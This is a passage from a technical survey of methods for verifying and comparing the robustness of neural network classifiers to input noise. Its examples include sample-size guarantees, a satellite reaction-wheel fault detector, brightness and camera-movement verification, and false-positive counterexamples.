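With fewer than 20 inputs, however, the distribution-free estimator often rated one of the two tied networks as more tolerant. Kielhöfer and colleagues give its confidence level as at least 95%, but a small sample can't provide that. With 20 inputs, there is a 36% chance that none is among the most fragile 5%, in which case the true margin lies below the smallest tolerance in the sample. The interval from their formula, from the smallest to the 4th smallest tolerance, contains the true margin only about 63% of the time. It takes 72 inputs to reduce that 36% chance to 2.5%.

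The figures of 100 and 200 inputs come from three small networks trained on one dataset. Networks with closer margins would need more inputs, because telling them apart requires narrower intervals. The repeated samples all came from the same stored values, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new images. The "ground truth" was itself an estimate from 850 values. At that sample size, the distribution-free interval runs from about the 31st to the 56th smallest tolerance, so a small difference between the two tied networks could go unnoticed.

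Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend measuring more inputs until the intervals separate. This avoids unnecessary checks, but the intervals can separate by chance, and comparing them after every new input produces a false winner more often than comparing them once. Comparing them only at a few sample sizes fixed in advance, such as 100, 200 and 400, limits the problem.

### When the log-normal assumption fails

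The margin depends on the most fragile inputs, where the log-normal curve fitted the digit classifiers worst. Suppose 85 inputs have a tolerance of 0.1 and 15 have a tolerance of 0.01. The 5% margin is 0.01, because more than 5% of the inputs fail at any larger bound. The log-normal estimator gives an interval from 0.014 to 0.023, which excludes the true value and overstates the network's tolerance. Measuring more inputs of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The distribution-free estimator gives 0.01 for both ends of the interval.

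On the three digit classifiers, the log-normal estimates agreed with the 850-value reference. But all three were trained in the ordinary way, and Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that most of their adversarially trained networks did not have log-normal tolerances. The distribution-free interval is therefore safer for comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, though it needs about twice as many inputs.

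### What a tested set says about new inputs

The earlier limit of about 9% for new leukemia patients, at 95% confidence, follows from the fact that all 32 examined patients passed at ±11% noise. If a share p of all such patients would fail at that bound, the chance that 32 independently chosen patients all pass is (1 − p)³². Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089.

The limit holds even though the ±11% came from the same 32 patients, because the calculation also gives the chance that the sample's lowest tolerance lies above the 8.9% quantile.

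| Independent inputs tested, all robust | Share of new inputs that could still fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure among the 32 would have raised the limit from 8.9% to 14%.

These limits are guaranteed only if new inputs come from the same population as the tested ones. They are not guaranteed for patients at a hospital whose instruments give systematically different readings. Several samples from one patient also provide less evidence than the same number from different patients.

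### One sample for many noise bounds

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of reasoning to every noise bound at once. For each sampled input, they record its tolerance and the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. They look for inputs with at least a given confidence and less than a given tolerance. If the sample contains none, such inputs must be rare among all inputs with at least that confidence.

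With 31,635 independent inputs, the method guarantees with 99% probability that fewer than 5% of sufficiently confident inputs have a lower tolerance than the sample indicates. This applies to any confidence level that at least 5% of inputs reach. Lowering both 5% figures to 1% requires 989,534 inputs. Most of the 31,635 inputs are needed because the guarantee covers all noise bounds and confidence levels together. About 2,100 would be enough for a single noise bound and confidence level chosen in advance.

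The required sample size doesn't grow with the network or the number of pixels, because each input contributes only two numbers. But the tolerances become harder to measure. Blohm and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, a verifier based on linear bounds, for networks with up to 1.66 million parameters. For their largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, they used only the PGD attack, so the guarantee for that network covers only the errors PGD would find.

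The inputs in the experiments were also not independent. Blohm and colleagues created the samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. For the digit classifiers, the validation images were 20% of the 60,000 training images, so a sample of 989,534 contains more than 80 noisy copies of each image on average. They provide a version of the theorem for samples whose distribution differs slightly from that of the real inputs, but it weakens quickly. If the probability of some event differs by 0.001 between the two distributions, the limit of 1% rises to 12%.

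In 211 of 230 trials, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantees. Blohm and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the noisy samples and the test images explains many of the other 19.

### Proofs for every possible input

A proof for all inputs would avoid sampling, but it has to leave out inputs near a boundary between classes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, much as Cheng and colleagues did for their maximum resilience. The paper distinguishes two properties.

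- Asymmetric robustness means that no perturbation within ε changes the class of a confident input.
- Symmetric robustness means that no two confident inputs within ε of each other belong to different classes.

The linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ shows the difference between the symmetric and asymmetric properties. If it converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, its confidence exceeds 75% when the score is above ln 3 ≈ 1.10 or below −1.10. A confident input lies at least 1.10/3 ≈ 0.37 from the boundary in ℓ∞, so the asymmetric property holds up to that distance. Two confident inputs of different classes are at least 0.73 apart, so at ε = 0.5 the classifier has the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one. The symmetric property is weaker, but it is enough if a person reviews every low-confidence answer.

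To prove either property, the verifier has to follow two inputs through the network at once. For a single input between 0 and 1 and a noise bound of 0.1, Athavale and colleagues write the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term cancels in the difference, which is 0.05(b − c) and never exceeds 0.1. Every pair of inputs within 0.1 of each other has this form. The verifier carries bounds on x, on y and on their difference through each layer. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a, b or c. Simply cutting the input range in half could miss pairs that lie on opposite sides of the cut.

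Earlier work on this problem handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues set a limit of two hours per check and verified an aircraft collision network with 300 ReLUs and a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from sensor readings. On the activity network, whose inputs range from −1 to 1, they proved the symmetric property at ε = 0.01 and 90% confidence in 11 seconds, but the asymmetric check timed out. At 60% confidence, they found a counterexample to the symmetric property.

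Such a proof covers no inputs if the network never reaches the required confidence. Athavale and colleagues found confident inputs for all their networks except the aircraft one, so the guarantee for that network might not apply to any input. A proof can also cover inputs that never occur. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner point out in *VeriFlow* that checking the entire input space includes meaningless inputs, and a network that fails only on those may be adequate in use.

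Confidence thresholds also make it hard to compare networks. If all the scores of the linear classifier are multiplied by 10, its answers and tolerances stay the same, but the classifier reaches 75% confidence at one tenth of the distance from the boundary. The largest ε with the asymmetric property falls from 0.37 to 0.037. Comparing two networks at equal confidence is therefore meaningful only if a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in both.

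### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both networks should be tested on the same images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences in tolerance between most digits, so the better network can look worse if its test set contains more of the fragile digits. Using the same images also makes it possible to compare tolerances image by image, which removes some of the variation caused by the images.

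The noise must also be measured the same way for both networks, including the same norm and input scale. Bastani and colleagues use a bound of 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which is 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. For percentage noise, the zero point of each unit also matters.

A comparison that uses a different verifier for each network may reflect the verifiers more than the networks. Marzari and colleagues report certified bounds up to 3.31 times as large as those from related work, using a method with probabilistic guarantees. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends complete verification for comparing networks, but the checks still have to finish.

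A single attack is not enough to compare two networks if one of them was trained against it. Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on counterexamples from an existing attack. The retrained network seemed more robust when they measured it with that attack, but not when they used their own method. They searched for the nearest misclassified input within the region around the original input where the network is linear. This method can miss a closer error outside that region, so it gives only an upper limit on the tolerance, but it was more accurate than the attack.

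The time limit affects how many checks remain undecided, especially at large noise bounds. Deng and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per check for most networks and an hour for the largest, while an earlier study had allowed five hours. They verified 99.8% of their candidate cases with three changed pixels but 86.6% with five. Computer speed also matters, because a faster computer can do more within the same time limit. Where checks remain undecided, the results show that one network is better only if its lowest possible robust accuracy is above the other's highest.

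VERONA, a package described on PyPI's *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework* page, can help keep these settings equal by testing several networks across multiple images and noise bounds from one script. The user still has to decide what to do with images that a network misclassifies without noise. Suppose A classifies 98 of 100 images correctly, including all 80 that B gets right. Both tolerate noise of 0.05 on those 80 images, and A tolerates 0.005 on its other 18.

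| Treatment of misclassified images | 5% margin of A | 5% margin of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network's own errors left out | 0.005 | 0.05 | B |
| Only images that both classify correctly | 0.05 | 0.05 | tie |
| Errors counted as zero tolerance | 0.005 | 0 | A |

Leaving out each network's own errors penalises A for correctly classifying 18 difficult images. Using only the images that both networks classify correctly gives a fair comparison of noise tolerance alone. Counting errors as zero tolerance suits choosing a network to use, because a wrong answer without noise is also a failure.

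## Realistic disturbances: satellite measurements and altered images

Even a fair comparison of two networks is of little use if the tested noise doesn't resemble the disturbances they will meet. Most of the tolerances so far allow every input value to change independently, but when a sensor drifts or a photograph gets darker, the values change together. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies such disturbances in a fault detector for satellites.

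### A fault detector for satellite wheels

A satellite turns by speeding up or slowing down heavy wheels inside it, called reaction wheels. Changes in a wheel's bearing friction often precede a failure. The fault detector classifies a wheel as normal or as having one of four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

The program receives a long series of measurements of the wheel's spin rate and friction. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related version that analyses about 80,000 measurements at a time. The program finds sudden jumps in friction and builds two histograms of their sizes. One network uses the first histogram to choose between "no C", C1, C2 and C3, and another uses the second to do the same for D. Simple thresholds identify A and B.

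Each network has a single hidden layer of ten ReLUs, which can be active or inactive in at most 1,024 combinations, so the verifier Marabou always returns a definite answer. It runs three queries per time series, one for each wrong class. Each query has 60 variables and 13 constraints, which are probably the ten ReLUs and three comparisons between class scores.

### Six disturbances and their strengths

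Longuet and colleagues chose six disturbances with the help of satellite experts and applied them to the measurements, before the program builds its histograms.

| Disturbance | What it does to the series | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Adds random values between −ε and ε | The mildest of the three random noises |
| Gaussian noise | Adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation ε | Worse than uniform noise |
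| Poisson noise | Adds random values that are never negative | The worst of the three |
| Linear trend | Adds a slowly growing error, as from a degrading sensor | No radical change |
| Missing data | Removes 0.1% to 50% of the measurements | No radical change for most classes |
| Amplitude scaling | Multiplies the whole series by a constant | Strong effect above 2% |

For the random noises, ε is a fraction of the signal's amplitude. Since the same ε does not mean the same amount of noise in each case, Longuet and colleagues compared disturbances by their signal-to-noise ratio,

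SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the signal ÷ power of the change),

where power is the average of the squared values. Scaling by a fraction ε changes every value by ε times itself, so its SNR is −20 log₁₀ ε, which is 60 decibels at 0.1%, 34 at 2% and 20 at 10%. They raised the strengths from 0.001 until the SNR fell to 20 decibels for scaling and 35 for the others, except missing data, for which it can't be computed. At 35 decibels, the typical change is about 1.8% of the typical signal value.

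At each strength, they measured the share of correctly classified series for which Marabou found no counterexample. They plotted these shares but stated only one threshold in the text, 2% for scaling. In an example with 0.5% Gaussian noise, Marabou found a counterexample that changes the classification from C1 to C2, so some series fail well below 2%.

Many of the errors only confused one level of urgency with another. When Longuet and colleagues counted only errors about whether an anomaly was present, all the results improved, and the networks were quite robust to scaling. The errors that remained under scaling were mostly missed anomalies, which are more dangerous than false alarms. Strong Poisson noise could make the networks miss up to 100% of anomalies.

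### An estimated set of disturbed inputs

These results are weaker than "verified" suggests, because Marabou can check the networks but not the Python program that turns measurements into histograms. To estimate which histograms a disturbance can produce, Longuet and colleagues disturbed each series ten times and recorded the lowest and highest value in each histogram bin. Marabou then checked every histogram between these limits, which they call the envelope.

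The envelope can miss histograms that the disturbance produces. If a bin's value varies continuously, an eleventh random copy has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten. If five bins vary independently, the chance that it falls outside the range in at least one of them is 63%.

Longuet and colleagues found that using 100 copies instead of ten widened the envelope by only about 2%. For values that follow a bell curve, the same increase in copies would typically widen the range by about 63%. The small increase suggests that most bins take only a few different values, perhaps because the program filters out much of the noise. This is reassuring for typical noise but not for the worst case because, as with random noise on images, a hundred random changes to tens of thousands of measurements are very unlikely to include the most damaging one.

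The envelope also contains histograms that no disturbance can produce. Suppose two copies have the values (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) in two bins that always add up to 1. The envelope then includes (0.6, 0.6), which is impossible. A counterexample at an impossible histogram shows a weakness of the network but not of the whole fault detector. Marabou accepts linear constraints, so the fixed sum could be added as one, but other impossible histograms would remain.

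Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, but consider it a rather good estimate. A proof for the envelope therefore gives no lower bound on the fault detector's tolerance, and a counterexample gives no upper bound.

For scaling, they varied the strength within a range such as 0.5ε to ε. A check at 2% then uses copies scaled by 1% to 2%, and its envelope may not contain the histograms of copies scaled by 0.5%. Robustness at one strength therefore no longer guarantees robustness at smaller ones, so a binary search could give a wrong result.

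In the same study, Longuet and colleagues also looked, without sampling, for regions in which the network for anomaly C always gives the same answer. The region for C1 contains histograms that stay within the limits of all known C1 histograms and whose weighted sum (the sum of each bin's value times its number) lies between 1.32 and 1.83. Marabou proved that the network classifies every histogram in this region as C1. The satellite can check whether a new histogram lies in the region, whatever disturbed the measurements. However, about 11% of the known C1 histograms lie outside it, and the researchers found no such region for C2 or for any class of anomaly D. The proof covers only the network's answer, not whether it is correct, so a disturbance that moves a non-C1 wheel's histogram into the region still causes an error.

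If a network reads the measurements directly, a verifier can set limits on them and sampling is unnecessary. The aerospace benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses such networks, which estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from 400 to 800 input values.

### Brightness and other changes with one parameter

A single number can describe some disturbances of images, such as a change in brightness. In the linear example with the score 2x₁ − x₂, raising the brightness by δ adds δ to both inputs, so the score at (3, 2) becomes 4 + δ. The classification changes only if the image gets darker by 4, whereas a change of 4/3 per input is enough when noise can alter each input separately. Every brightness change of size up to ε also lies within the ℓ∞ bound ε, so the tolerance for brightness is never smaller than the ℓ∞ tolerance, but it can be much larger.

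*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) introduced VeeP, which verifies a classifier's robustness to changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. VeeP adds the change as an extra layer in front of the network, so the verifier's bounds reflect how the pixels change together. The bounds are still too loose over a wide range of brightness, so VeeP splits the range and verifies the pieces one by one.

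The choice of pieces strongly affects the number of checks. Suppose x is the change in brightness and the score is 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), the earlier example with a tolerance of 1. Interval arithmetic certifies a piece from a to b if 1 + a − 2b is positive. Starting from 0, the first piece can reach almost 0.5, the second almost 0.75 and the third almost 0.875. Each piece covers almost half the remaining distance to 1, so ten pieces are enough to certify the range from 0 to 0.999. If the pieces are equal, they must all be as narrow as the last one requires, which takes 1,000 checks. Branch and bound, which starts with the whole range and halves a piece whenever a check fails, needs 21 checks, ten of which fail.

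VeeP uses earlier checks to estimate how clearly the verifier will certify a piece of a given width and how much of the range it will certify per second. For the next piece, it chooses the width with the highest estimated speed among those it predicts the verifier will certify. After a failure it tries a smaller piece, and it stops when pieces of the minimum width (0.00001 in the experiments) repeatedly fail.

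Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen first searched a grid of values for the smallest change that causes an error, then measured how much of the range up to that change each method could certify. On average, VeeP certified at least 96% of the range in 29 minutes. Of the two older methods, branch and bound averaged 74% of the range in 54 minutes, and equal pieces averaged 73% in 62 minutes. The table shows four of the 14 test cases, each averaged over 50 images.

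| Images and change | Smallest change found to cause an error | VeeP | Branch and bound | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 0.61 | 100% in 0.5 min | 100% in 1.2 min | 98% in 4.1 min |
| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast | 0.30 each | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min | 30% in 164 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 0.99 | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 0.16 | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min | 52% in 71 min |

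Unlike the satellite envelope, these proofs cover every value in the certified range. The average tolerance for lightness in the last row is therefore between roughly 0.15 and 0.16, a narrow interval for a network with 444,000 neurons.

However, the proofs cover only perfectly regular changes. A photograph that gets brighter and also picks up a little sensor noise lies outside the certified set. VeeP handles at most two parameters at once, and the number of pieces grows quickly as parameters are added. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) combines rotations of up to 2° with small changes in contrast and brightness. Dividing each of the three ranges into four parts gives 64 checks per image, and ten parts give 1,000.

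### Rotations and camera movements

Later work in the same field concentrates on rotations and camera movements, which shift image content between pixels. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG, a faster version of a 2019 method called DeepG. It also begins by sampling: it rotates the image by a number of angles and fits straight lines below and above each pixel's sampled values. It then computes how fast the pixel can change between samples and moves the lines outward by a proven margin. For example, if a pixel changes by at most 0.2 per degree and the samples are 0.1° apart, every angle is within 0.05° of a sample, so a margin of 0.01 is enough.

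The satellite envelope lacks this margin. Adding one would be hard, because the satellite program tests at each moment whether the friction has jumped. A tiny change in the measurements can create or remove a jump, so there is no limit on how fast a histogram can change.

Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that run on graphics processors, which makes it up to 526 times as fast. Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

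*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to three-dimensional camera movements, for flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns sideways by 1°, the centre of the picture shifts by about 17 pixels, but a point 500 pixels from the centre can shift by 22. Simple rotations and shifts of the image can't reproduce this difference.

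An ℓ∞ bound is a poor substitute here, because a small turn can change a pixel at the edge of a sign from black to white. Covering this change would require a bound of 1, the entire brightness range, and no useful classifier is robust to that. Durand and colleagues found that some networks from the verification contest were consistently weak against camera movements, and a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible was also vulnerable.

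### Counterexamples whose correct label has changed

A large enough disturbance can change what an image shows. If it makes a 4 look like a 9, a classifier that answers "9" is right, but a verifier still reports a counterexample. The same can happen with measurements. The classifier in the earlier example reports a fever at 38 °C or above, so its tolerance for a patient at 37 °C is one degree. A tolerance of three degrees would be worse, because the classifier would miss a fever of 39 °C.

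The satellite results for scaling may include such cases. The histograms of C1, C2 and C3 occupy different positions, and scaling moves all the friction jumps towards larger or smaller values, so a scaled C1 series may look just like an unscaled C2 series. If the sensor caused the change, classifying the series as C2 is an error, but if the wheel's friction really increased, it may be correct. The histogram alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

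In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to count these cases. They ran α,β-CROWN on three digit classifiers and three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 images from each dataset. Because there were thousands of counterexamples, too many to inspect by hand, they replaced the human expert with an ensemble of other classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. The ensemble accepts a label if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, choose it. A counterexample counts as a false positive if the ensemble accepts the tested network's answer for the disturbed image.

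Afzal and colleagues report that 6.9% of counterexamples for digits and 1.95% for photographs are false positives. These figures match only the first network of each group, at a noise bound of 0.03. Over all their checks, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4%) are false positives.

To test the ensemble, they inspected the counterexamples for those two first networks themselves.

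| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples inspected | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| False positives that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| All false positives found by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives 12.86% for digits, but its own counts lead to 11.4%, which also agrees with its figure of 88.63% for genuine errors.)

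The ensemble agrees with the human verdict on over 90% of all counterexamples, but it found only 35 of the 79 false positives among the digits and 8 of the 35 among the photographs. It is therefore a poor substitute for a person on the cases it was meant to find. The human verdicts are also open to doubt, because the researchers judged their own cases and some of these digits are ambiguous.

False positives may still have little effect on measured robustness, because a verifier stops at the first counterexample and the same image may have another that is a clear error. Afzal and colleagues therefore had the verifier search only for counterexamples that produced an answer the ensemble did not accept for the original image. On the first digit network, the number of images certified at 0.03 rose from 294 to 307 out of 993. Across all three digit networks and both noise bounds, the certified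 share rose from 28.5% to 29.7%. Most images with a counterexample still had one under the looser rule.

However, if the ensemble accepts both 4 and 9 for an image, the looser rule allows the network to label every disturbed version a 9, including those that are clearly a 4. This problem should grow with the noise bound, because larger changes are more likely to alter what the image shows. A tolerance of 0.3 per pixel is therefore harder to interpret than one of 0.03.

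### Comparing a tolerance with a sensor's error

A measured tolerance is useful in practice only if one can compare it with the errors of the sensors that supply the inputs. Both must be in the same units, but the network's inputs are usually rescaled measurements.

In an invented example, a pressure sensor covers 0 to 200 bar with a maximum error of 0.5% of its full range, or 1 bar. The network receives (reading − 80) ÷ 25, so an error of 1 bar becomes 0.04. If a verifier has certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 for an input, the network tolerates errors of up to 1.5 bar there, and the sensor is accurate enough. If the sensor also drifts by up to 0.2 bar a year, the remaining 0.5 bar covers the drift for at least two and a half years.

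Suppose the same network also uses a flow sensor with a maximum error of 1 litre per minute, and divides its readings by 4. That error becomes 0.25, far above the radius of 0.06. This doesn't prove the network fails, because the radius applies the same limit to both inputs. The right check gives each input its own range, ±0.04 for pressure and ±0.25 for flow, and most verifiers accept such ranges.

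If the specified error of 1 bar is a standard deviation rather than a maximum, some errors will be larger, and a proof for ±1 bar doesn't cover them. In a window of 80,000 measurements with Gaussian noise, about 216 errors exceed three standard deviations. In that case, one can choose a wider bound or estimate the probability of failure.

For the satellite, even the right units are not enough, because no sensor measures the friction directly. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues calculate it from the motor current and from the difference between two spin-rate readings divided by the time between them. If each reading can be wrong by e, the difference can be wrong by 2e, and dividing by a short time makes the error in the friction larger still. To find out whether a particular spin sensor is good enough, an engineer would therefore have to disturb the spin readings and calculate the friction from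 them, instead of disturbing the two series separately.
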